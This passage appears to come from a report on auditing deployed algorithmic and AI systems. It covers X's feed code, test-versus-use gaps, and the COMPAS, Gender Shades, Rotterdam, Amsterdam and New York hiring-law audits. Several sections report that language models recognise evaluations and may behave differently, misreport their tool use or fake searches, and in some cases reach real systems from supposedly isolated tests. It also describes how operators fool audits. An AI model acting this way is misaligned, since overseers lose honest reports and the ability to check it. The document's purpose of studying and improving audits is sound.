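Until then, outsiders can test the published rules against real feeds. Under the August code, ranked posts should be no more than 48 hours old. Volunteers could save their feeds with a browser extension, as participants in the experiment on X's feed did, and researchers could look for older posts, leaving out adverts and other inserted items. A few clear violations would show that the published code is wrong or incomplete. Finding none would be weaker evidence that X runs the published code, because a different program could follow the same rule.

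The labels X puts on accounts and posts offer another test. In August, X began a trial of a page called Under the Hood, where a randomly chosen group of users can download a summary of their labels from the past month. In the published code, certain spam labels keep a post out of strangers' feeds but leave it visible to followers. If an author had such a label and strangers kept finding the post in their For You feeds, something would be wrong with the code or the label. Social Media Today reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, has suggested that users give the code and their account data to a language model and ask what affects their visibility. The answer could explain the published rules, but it couldn't show whether X follows them.

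X could go further and give users a record of their own feeds, with the candidate posts, the predicted probabilities, the weights, any labels and the version number. A user could then repeat the multiplication and see whether it produces the order on her screen. This would bring the feed much closer to Community Notes, and it wouldn't require X to publish the trained model or anyone else's history. To check the predictions themselves, someone would still have to run the full-size Phoenix model on the same inputs, or X would have to prove that it had done so.

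## Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour in use?

Even if X proved that its published code was the code in use, a test of that code could misrepresent what users receive. The test cases may differ from real ones. Components that work separately may fail when combined. The operator may treat auditors differently from everyone else, or the model may respond differently to inputs that resemble a test. These problems need different remedies, and repeating the same test won't fix any of them.

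### A different mix of cases

Suppose the benefits agency tests its pipeline on 10,000 old files and finds 50 wrong decisions, an error rate of 0.5%. In use, the pipeline gets 3% of cases wrong, although nobody has changed the model or the threshold. The error rate is higher because the pipeline gets 10% of scanned handwritten forms wrong, compared with 0.1% of online forms, and handwritten forms are much more common in use than in the test.

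| | Test files | Errors in the test | Real files | Errors in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online forms | 9,600 | 10 | 7,100 | 7 |
| Paper forms | 400 | 40 | 2,900 | 290 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 10,000 | 297 (3%) |

This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a test and the inputs in use. The overall error rate is the average of the rates for the two kinds of form, weighted by how common each one is:

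(0.71 × 0.1%) + (0.29 × 10%) ≈ 3%

An auditor who knows the real mix can therefore correct the test result without running anything again, and the agency could publish the mix without revealing anyone's file. The correction is rough because the test included only 400 paper forms. Their true error rate could plausibly be from 7% to 13%, which puts the overall rate between about 2% and 4%. If the test had included no paper forms, the auditor could not make the correction.

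The mix of cases in real use also changes over time. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* notes that people adapt to a system's outputs and find unplanned uses for it. If claimants learned that the agency kept misreading paper forms, more of them would apply online, and the error rate would fall even though the pipeline had not improved.

There is some evidence of this kind of drift in ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real conversations. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, note that the company also changed its system prompts during these periods, so users' requests may not fully explain the variation.

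Many tests also use only one language. In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) tested six open-weight models in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. They compared well-known sets of fixed questions with two tests they had translated from English, with native speakers checking the translations. One generates maths problems from templates by changing names and numbers. The other gives the model instructions that a program can check, such as how to begin or end its answer.

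Qwen3-8B's best and worst scores across English, French and Spanish were 3 points apart on a multiple-choice reading test, but 31 points apart on the instructions test. In Yoruba, the six models scored between 12% and 23% on the instructions test, compared with 56% to 88% in English. In maths, however, Qwen3-8B's gap between the three European languages was smaller on the new test (8.6 points) than on the old one (14.4).

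The paper's abstract also reports that maths scores fell by 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish when templates replaced the fixed questions. These figures are hard to reconcile with the ranges in the results. In English, the six models scored from 44% to 86% on the fixed questions and from 49% to 87% on the templates. The instructions test is better evidence that performance depends on language.

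None of this measured real use. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract based on 35 interviews and a survey of over 400 audit tools, cites the six-language work as evidence that evaluation tools fail to capture real-world behaviour. This claim goes further than the data, which only compare one test with another. Still, a Yoruba-speaking claimant who needs a chatbot to follow instructions would learn little from its score on an English reading test.

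### Parts that work separately and fail together

Suppose the agency's database returns 0 when it has no address history for a claimant. The database passes its tests, because 0 is its documented code for a missing record. The scoring model also passes, because a claimant who has spent zero months at a British address should get a high score. When the agency connects the two, the pipeline stops payments to people whose records are missing.

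Problems like this are integration failures, which arise from how parts work together. Davis and colleagues begin their review of such failures with the Boeing 737 MAX 8, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They write that Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review and that the pilots lacked training in countering its errors. Aviation regulators have long required separate audits of how an aircraft's systems work together, and Davis and colleagues asked whether anyone does the same for AI.

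One review screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 about AI audits that examined connections beyond the model. Nearly two thirds of these proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. About six checked compatibility, meaning whether the connected parts worked together. Some audits, including one of software that classifies skin cancers, claimed to cover a system but measured only its model.

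The review distinguishes three places where integration can fail. The first is between components of one system, as with the missing address history. The second is between a system and its surroundings, for example if caseworkers approve every suspension the pipeline suggests because they have no time to read the files. The third is between two AI systems, for example if the agency used a commercial language model to summarise files for its scoring model, and an update to the language model changed what the summaries left out. Davis and colleagues found that suppliers of general-purpose models and the organisations that build on them rarely audited the whole chain together.

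The review covers how people audit integrated systems, so it doesn't show how often those systems fail. Its searches date from November 2024, before much of the recent work on AI agents. Still, it gives good reason to ask what the auditors ran in an "AI system audit".

Agents make it harder to predict behaviour in use from tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that an agent in an assembled system receives its inputs from other agents instead of from its testers. The agents' interactions emerge as the system runs, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Two agents can each give a valid answer, but those answers can contradict each other when a third agent combines them. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with three possible states each have 59,049 combinations of states.

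*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will run in use and letting them interact for many rounds in a closed environment, because some failures take time to develop. This is sensible but expensive, and it is unclear how common such failures are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there is still little empirical evidence about new kinds of behaviour between agents, and that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

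Even a good test of the whole system can go out of date. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes a system whose tools or retrieved information change while its old safety evidence stays on file. The system still appears to comply, though nobody has tested the version in use.

### Operators who recognise the auditor

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Repeating the laboratory test would have kept producing the same low readings, but measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road would have shown higher emissions.

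An online service can do the same if it can tell which requests come from an auditor. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women. An auditor sends 100 applications from each group. The lender recognises them, rejects ten men it would normally accept, and accepts ten women it would normally reject. The auditor sees 50% approval for both groups, while real applicants get the same decisions as before.

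*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one channel to the system can't detect this kind of manipulation, however many requests they send. The auditor needs evidence from another source to compare with the system's answers.

An auditor may be able to detect a lender that changes its model's answers to pass a fairness test by using cases for which the auditor already knows the right answer. Suppose the lender's normal model gets 20 of the 200 applications wrong. If the lender changes 20 answers that were right, the number of errors doubles, and an auditor who knows how accurate such models usually are should become suspicious. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works only if the auditor keeps the cases secret. A lender that knows which answers the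 auditor expects can choose its changes so that the results look both fair and believable. The proof assumes that some set of answers would look both fair and believable, which is reasonable, since otherwise the auditor would know before starting that the lender was either unfair or lying.

In the paper's experiments with photographs of celebrities and American employment records, platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The auditor had up to 5,000 cases. When the task was to decide whether someone in a photograph was smiling, the amount a platform could hide fell towards zero as the number of cases grew. On harder tasks the platform could still hide some unfairness, because honest models also make many mistakes on them, so the altered answers don't stand out.

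These experiments assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the platform recognises every audit request and sees them all before answering any. A newspaper that sends requests one at a time from ordinary-looking accounts is harder to fool.

In some audits, the operator hands over a sample of its records instead of the auditor sending requests, and the auditor calculates whether the decisions are fair. A common measure is the disparate impact ratio, the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the other. If 40% of women and 60% of men are approved, the ratio is 0.67, below the usual minimum of 0.8. A dishonest operator could raise it by choosing a sample with more approved women and fewer approved men, even if every record is real.

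Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, measured how far an operator could manipulate a sample without detection. They used several methods to doctor samples from seven datasets, then applied seven statistical tests that compare a sample with the full data. For four of the datasets, the table shows the highest ratio that passed every test.

| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
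|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income, US population data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Income, Adult census data | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No increase passed |

The fraud data were the easiest to doctor because only about 1% of the cases were positive. A 10% sample had 2,000 records, of which only about 20 would be positive. With so few positives, even an honest random sample could easily give a misleading ratio, so the statistical tests have little evidence for detecting a doctored one.

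*Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) describes earlier research as showing that a platform can always produce a doctored dataset that passes for a real one. Lafargue and colleagues' results are less bleak, since in four of the seven datasets no doctored sample reached 0.8 without failing at least one test. But the tests require the full data, which a regulator might be able to demand and the public usually can't.

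The best defence against doctoring is to draw a random sample, which the operator can't choose, after the operator has committed to its full list of cases. Random checks of cryptographic proofs work in a similar way. Lafargue and colleagues also recommend larger samples and a combination of tests, since some methods of doctoring pass one test but fail another. Donated letters or feeds can provide another check, as they do for official platform data.

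It is harder to say how often operators cheat. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two cases involving Meta. In one, the company gave researchers inconsistent data. In the other, Facebook's algorithm behaved differently before and during a study. Neither case proves that Meta intended to cheat, but either could have made the researchers' results wrong, and the same precautions would help against honest mistakes.

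### Models that recognise a test

A model may also respond differently to a test even if its operator does nothing to cause the difference. An attentive human might suspect that Petri's hospital scenario, for example, is a trap. Models can often tell when they are being tested too, according to *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

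Williams and colleagues measured it in 2026 by comparing GPT-5.2's behaviour in six groups of tests with its behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations.

| What they measured | In tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in a test of its alignment | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
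| The model reasons about how others are overseeing it | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The first row shows how well the model can detect a test when asked. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The other rows show how often it considered unprompted that it might be in a test, which is more relevant to how it behaves. These rates may be too low, because a model could notice a test without mentioning it. The tests in this comparison were also fairly artificial, and OpenAI notes that many of its usual evaluations draw on real traffic.

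There is less evidence about how much this awareness changes behaviour. Williams and colleagues used a model to judge from GPT-5.2's written reasoning whether thoughts about being tested had affected its decisions. The judging model flagged such effects more often in alignment tests than in realistic conversations. This is suggestive, but a model's written reasoning may not be what causes its behaviour. A better experiment would give GPT-5.2 the same task with and without a clue that it is being tested, and compare its behaviour.

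Outsiders usually can't read a commercial model's full reasoning, but they can ask another model whether each of their transcripts looks like a test, then rewrite the scenarios it flags. Petri Dish uses real coding assistants to try to make tests more realistic.

### Replaying real conversations

Users' past requests are the most realistic source of test cases. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Another model graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model. After release, they graded the new model's real conversations in the same way and compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

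Replay largely solved the problem of models recognising tests. With replay, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations.

Replay also did well at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had caused trouble before. Of the 13 changes of at least 1.5 times that both methods covered, replay got the direction right in 12 and the existing tests in 7. Three of the existing tests' six misses were ties on extremist content, which those tests had not found in any of the models.

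Predicting the actual rates was harder. The main hypothesis for GPT-5.4 was that replay would beat assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The results didn't support this. Replay was better for 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
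|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. Replay predicted that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and replay's forecast was about 21 times too low. But replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the simple forecast missed completely.

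To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through the same model. This would have reproduced the real rates if the only problem had been a change in what users asked, but it didn't. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live service, which mattered more in this study than the change in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

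Replay is poor at finding rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and anyone who had opted out of having their data used to improve the models, so its rates may not apply to them.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat with each of three models. WildChat was collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better on a given problem 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for a rough comparison of chatbots,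 but too unreliable for deciding whether a model is safe enough. It is also of little use for judging agents, since WildChat consists of ordinary chats.

### Tests that reach real systems

An agent's actions are harder to replay than a conversation. If an old session included deleting a file, the new model needs a file to delete, and giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and past results from similar actions. They tried this on records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent. A model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, the judging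 model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

In 2026, several developers disclosed that models in supposedly isolated tests had reached real systems, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion. These tests were meant to predict harm but caused it. An agent that mistakes a real company's server for part of a test may attack it more readily than it would in ordinary use.

Real websites and accounts make a test harder to recognise, but they also increase the damage if the isolation fails. Williams and colleagues let their simulator read from network services but not change anything. Someone running a free tool at home can take similar precautions by blocking network access, checking that the block works before starting the agent, and leaving out real passwords.

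### Forecasts that outsiders can check

Researchers can find out whether a test predicts behaviour in use by publishing a prediction before release and measuring the behaviour afterwards. Williams and colleagues did much of this. They registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on a public site on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and revised them on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors in the forecasts.

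The revisions affected one conclusion. When the researchers tested whether replay predicted rates better than OpenAI's existing tests, the original forecasts gave a *p*-value of 0.13, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The revised forecasts gave 0.006 and the corrected analysis gave 0.047. The paper reports all three values and warns against treating the last as confirmation. Because the original forecasts were public, readers can see that the result depended on changes made after release.

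OpenAI still chose the conversations, ran the grader and reported the results. A more convincing trial would have an independent group grade a random sample of real conversations, using categories and instructions fixed before release. Outsiders could register their own forecasts from public data, but to check them they would need the operator to publish the real rates or let someone measure them.

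Checking a forecast against real use need not take much work when the failure is common. Suppose the benefits agency registers a forecast that its pipeline will get 0.5% of cases wrong, and an independent caseworker checks 300 real decisions chosen at random. The chance of finding five or more errors is about 2% if the forecast is right and about 95% if the true rate is 3%. Rarer failures need larger samples. Even at the rate OpenAI eventually observed, 300 conversations would probably have contained no calculator hacking, but about 10,000 would have been enough to show that the forecast for it was probably too low.

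## What earlier audits of deployed systems found and changed

Several investigators have compared what a deployed system decided with what it should have decided. Some had only public records, while others had access to the model. Their findings often held up, but the operators did not always change anything.

### COMPAS: public records and later arrests

In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, audited COMPAS, a score that it could neither inspect nor query. COMPAS, then sold by Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

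ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records, and looked for new arrests within two years. Some matches were wrong because of misspelt names or dates, and the error rate in a random sample of 400 cases was 3.75%.

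COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk. The reporters treated everything above that as higher risk, which left these counts for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS's mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants had received a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants.

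ProPublica also wrote that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time. That figure is the share of people with higher scores who were arrested again. COMPAS's overall accuracy, which also counts correct low scores, was 65% in the table's full sample of 7,214 people.

Northpointe rejected the analysis. According to ProPublica, the company disclosed the basics of its formula shortly before publication, including its use of education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary. Northpointe later argued that the reporters had chosen the wrong test. It said the label should mean the same thing for every defendant, because a judge sees the score without knowing whether the defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores had a new arrest.

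### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Both sides had calculated their figures correctly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that a score generally can't pass both tests when one group reoffends more often than the other.

Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, which was Northpointe's measure. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk. These are linked by simple counting:

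FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the high-risk label is never wrong. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
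| Reoffenders labelled low-risk | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The label is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, but people in Group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive it as those in Group B. Raising Group B's false positive rate to 40% would mean labelling another 160 people who do not reoffend as high-risk. The label would then be right for only 180 of the 460 people labelled in Group B (39%), and a judge would have to interpret it differently for each group.

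In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (61%) and FNR (37%) for both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of 42% and 26%, so about three quarters of the gap ProPublica found would remain. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance persisted with a stricter cutoff for "higher risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

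The proof shows that someone has to choose which kind of error to equalise, not that COMPAS was fair. That choice depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score means jail, false positives matter a great deal. The data also record arrests rather than offences. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in *p* comes from policing, and a score trained to predict arrests will reproduce it.

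Because ProPublica published its data, other people could check it for mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an important mistake in how the reporters chose whom to include. They meant to exclude anyone they had followed for less than two years, but kept such people if they had already reoffended. This raised the overall rate of reoffending to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. ProPublica's main finding still held, because the false positive rate is calculated only among people who didn't reoffend and the false negative rate only among people who did, so both barely changed. The error has more effect on the measure Northpointe preferred.

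Northpointe defended its score, and the audit led to no agreed repair. The clearest official response came from another state in July 2016, when the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State v. Loomis*, allowed judges to keep using COMPAS at sentencing but required a written warning about its limits, including questions about its treatment of minority offenders. The audit also changed research on fairness. Chouldechova and others used the published data to work out which definitions of fairness conflict, but neither this work nor the ruling changed anyone's score in Broward County.

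### Gender Shades: outputs from chosen inputs

An auditor who can send inputs to a system can choose ones whose right answers are already known, rather than wait for outcomes. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, with only black-box access, tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

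The services' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. An average over all the faces would have hidden most of this difference.

IBM and Microsoft replied that they were improving their services. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then ran the same test again in August 2018, adding two companies that the first audit had not named. Their follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

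| Service | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. This is the best evidence in these cases that a public finding led to a correction, because the auditors measured the same thing before and after. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that being named made a difference, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody had measured those two companies earlier, and they might have been improving as well.

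The companies also knew which faces a second test would use, so some of the improvement could be specific to those faces. IBM tested its new version on different photographs and found an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found 17.0%. Part of the gap may come from how each counted low-confidence answers, but it still shows why outsiders need to check a company's claim that it has fixed a problem.

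Buolamwini and Gebru could not tell from their audit why the services failed. They suspected that the training photographs were unrepresentative, but they couldn't see them. The companies could, which was enough for them to fix the services. Better accuracy did not address the concerns of people who objected to classifying faces by gender at all. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classification feature.

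### Rotterdam: the model file

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year by their risk of breaking the rules. People near the top could face an investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, used freedom of information laws to request such models from several European authorities. Unusually, Rotterdam handed over the model file. The reporters also obtained its training data, which came from 12,707 earlier investigations, and published their findings with *WIRED* in March 2023.

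With the file, they could run tests much like those the claimant of the invented benefits agency would like to run at home. They made up recipients, ran them through the model, changed one characteristic and ran them again. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, the recipient's command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions. Being female, a parent or young, or speaking poor Dutch, could all move a person up the ranking. Poor Dutch is closely associated with being a migrant.

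ProPublica could show that COMPAS made different mistakes for different groups, but not which questions on the form were responsible. The Rotterdam reporters could name the inputs and also look in the training data for groups that the model was unlikely to learn about properly because the city had investigated few of their members.

The city cooperated with the reporters and let them publish, saying that others could learn from the case. By then the model had been out of use for more than a year. Rotterdam's own Court of Audit, which reviews the city's spending and policies, had warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city suspended it that year. The journalists' work showed the public what the model had done, but it didn't lead to the suspension.

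### Amsterdam: the city's cooperation

Amsterdam knew about such failures and tried to build a fair model. Its system, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications for closer review. It used 15 characteristics, none of them nationality or gender, and a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project. The city later gave reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* extensive access to the model and its test results, and they published their investigation in June 2025.

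The city's first tests found that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Developers reduced the gap by reweighting the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. In 2023 the city tried the revised model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than people without Dutch nationality, and women more often than men. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the pilot that November.

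Access to the weights would not have revealed this before the pilot. The developers had full access and had already checked for bias, but the problem appeared only with new applicants. The city found it by measuring each group's results on real cases, and acted before Smart Check had become part of normal work. In Amsterdam, too, the correction came before publication, when reporters gave the public an account of a failure that most organisations would have kept to themselves.

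### New York's law requiring public audits

New York City tried to make public findings routine for automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) has required employers that use such tools to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates disparate impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The city's law doesn't require the usual minimum of 0.8, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it.

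*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job seekers could find audit results. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The searches and a follow-up survey of employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same model. The first gives its score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 35% and the interview 40%, so it doesn't. Neither candidates nor researchers can see these weights. An employer without a report may have no such tool,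 have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply, had stopped using them for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this change made hiring there any fairer.

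Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which seems suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas before the students began looking. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a full year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

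Employers also left a fifth of the ratios out of their reports, mostly those for indigenous groups, because auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This rule avoids misleading figures from tiny samples, but the people least likely to appear in the data can't learn how the tool treats them. Employers have to publish the audit but usually rent the tool from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors normally see the training data or the tool's inner workings.

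More reports had appeared by early November 2024, when Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44, covering 116 audits. They searched differently from the students, so the two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law depended on complaints from people who could seldom tell that anything was wrong. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

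These figures come from a law firm's summary, and a potential problem isn't a proven violation. Still, both reviews covered audits that companies had posted publicly, and the department, which can impose fines, had missed most of the potential problems. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, interviewing employers and seeing demonstrations of their tools.

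A candidate who finds a poor result can't sue under this law. An employer must tell her how to request another selection process but doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, so her only certain way to avoid the tool is not to apply.

### Why most tools stop at evaluation

New York's law assumes that once somebody has calculated a ratio, other people will use it to bring about a change. Most of the available software helps with the calculation and leaves the rest to them. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them, and catalogued the tools on offer. The published catalogue has 435, as Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, reports. An earlier version with 390 gives this breakdown, in which a tool can count towards more than one stage:

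| Stage of an audit | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting standards, such as principles and checklists | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data from outside | 42 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Access provided by the operator | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

"Tool" has a broad meaning here. Among the standards are 75 statements of principles and similar documents, which don't measure anything.

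One reason for the imbalance is that a program for calculating impact ratios works equally well for welfare, hiring and bail, while the work of identifying harms and obtaining redress doesn't transfer easily between cases. Finding out whom a system harms requires talking to the people affected, and obtaining redress requires knowledge of the local law and the body that hears appeals. Interviewees said these stages had the least money and the least understood methods. Large companies also build many of the most popular tools for analysing performance, and those tools tend to use definitions of fairness and explanation already common in academic papers. Companies can use such measures to improve their own products, but they have much less reason to pay for tools that help their critics organise.

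An auditor also has to know that a system exists. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a separate review of New York City's use of AI, which noted that the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools. If the invented benefits agency never listed its scoring model, the claimant's letter might be the only sign that the model exists.

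Collecting data brings legal risks. Several auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they feared prosecution under a broadly worded American law against unauthorised computer access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its adverts with donated data. One journalist said they needed a lot of legal advice before releasing a single tool, but still preferred working from outside the company because "the outputs are the real-life impact" and an invited auditor sees only what the company chooses.

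Some of the missing tools would be simple. Ojewale and colleagues found no registry of audit reports. New York has no central collection of the reports its law requires, so students looking for them had to click through an average of 19 pages per search. A list of links would have saved most of that work. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, an existing advocacy tool, lets people who fight benefit cuts made by algorithms share resources. It is probably more useful to claimants than another tool for calculating fairness metrics would be.

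### What made a correction more likely

Kun defines accountability as a relationship in which a forum, such as a court or regulator, can demand information, discuss it with those responsible and impose a sanction. The audits supplied a good deal of information, but they differed much more in whether anyone who could change the system had to respond.

More access did not reliably lead to more change. Gender Shades had access only to outputs and produced the fastest measured improvement. The Rotterdam reporters had the model and its data, but an official auditor's warning had already led the city to stop using it. Their access let them explain the harm better, which is valuable to other cities considering buying such a model.

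Audits worked better when the operator couldn't dispute what counted as a mistake. No company could argue that calling a woman a man was right by some other standard. Northpointe, however, cited a respectable measure by which COMPAS did well, and the argument moved from the county's decisions to the definition of fairness. An auditor facing an operator like Northpointe would do better to agree on the measure beforehand, or to report several and explain who is harmed by each kind of error.

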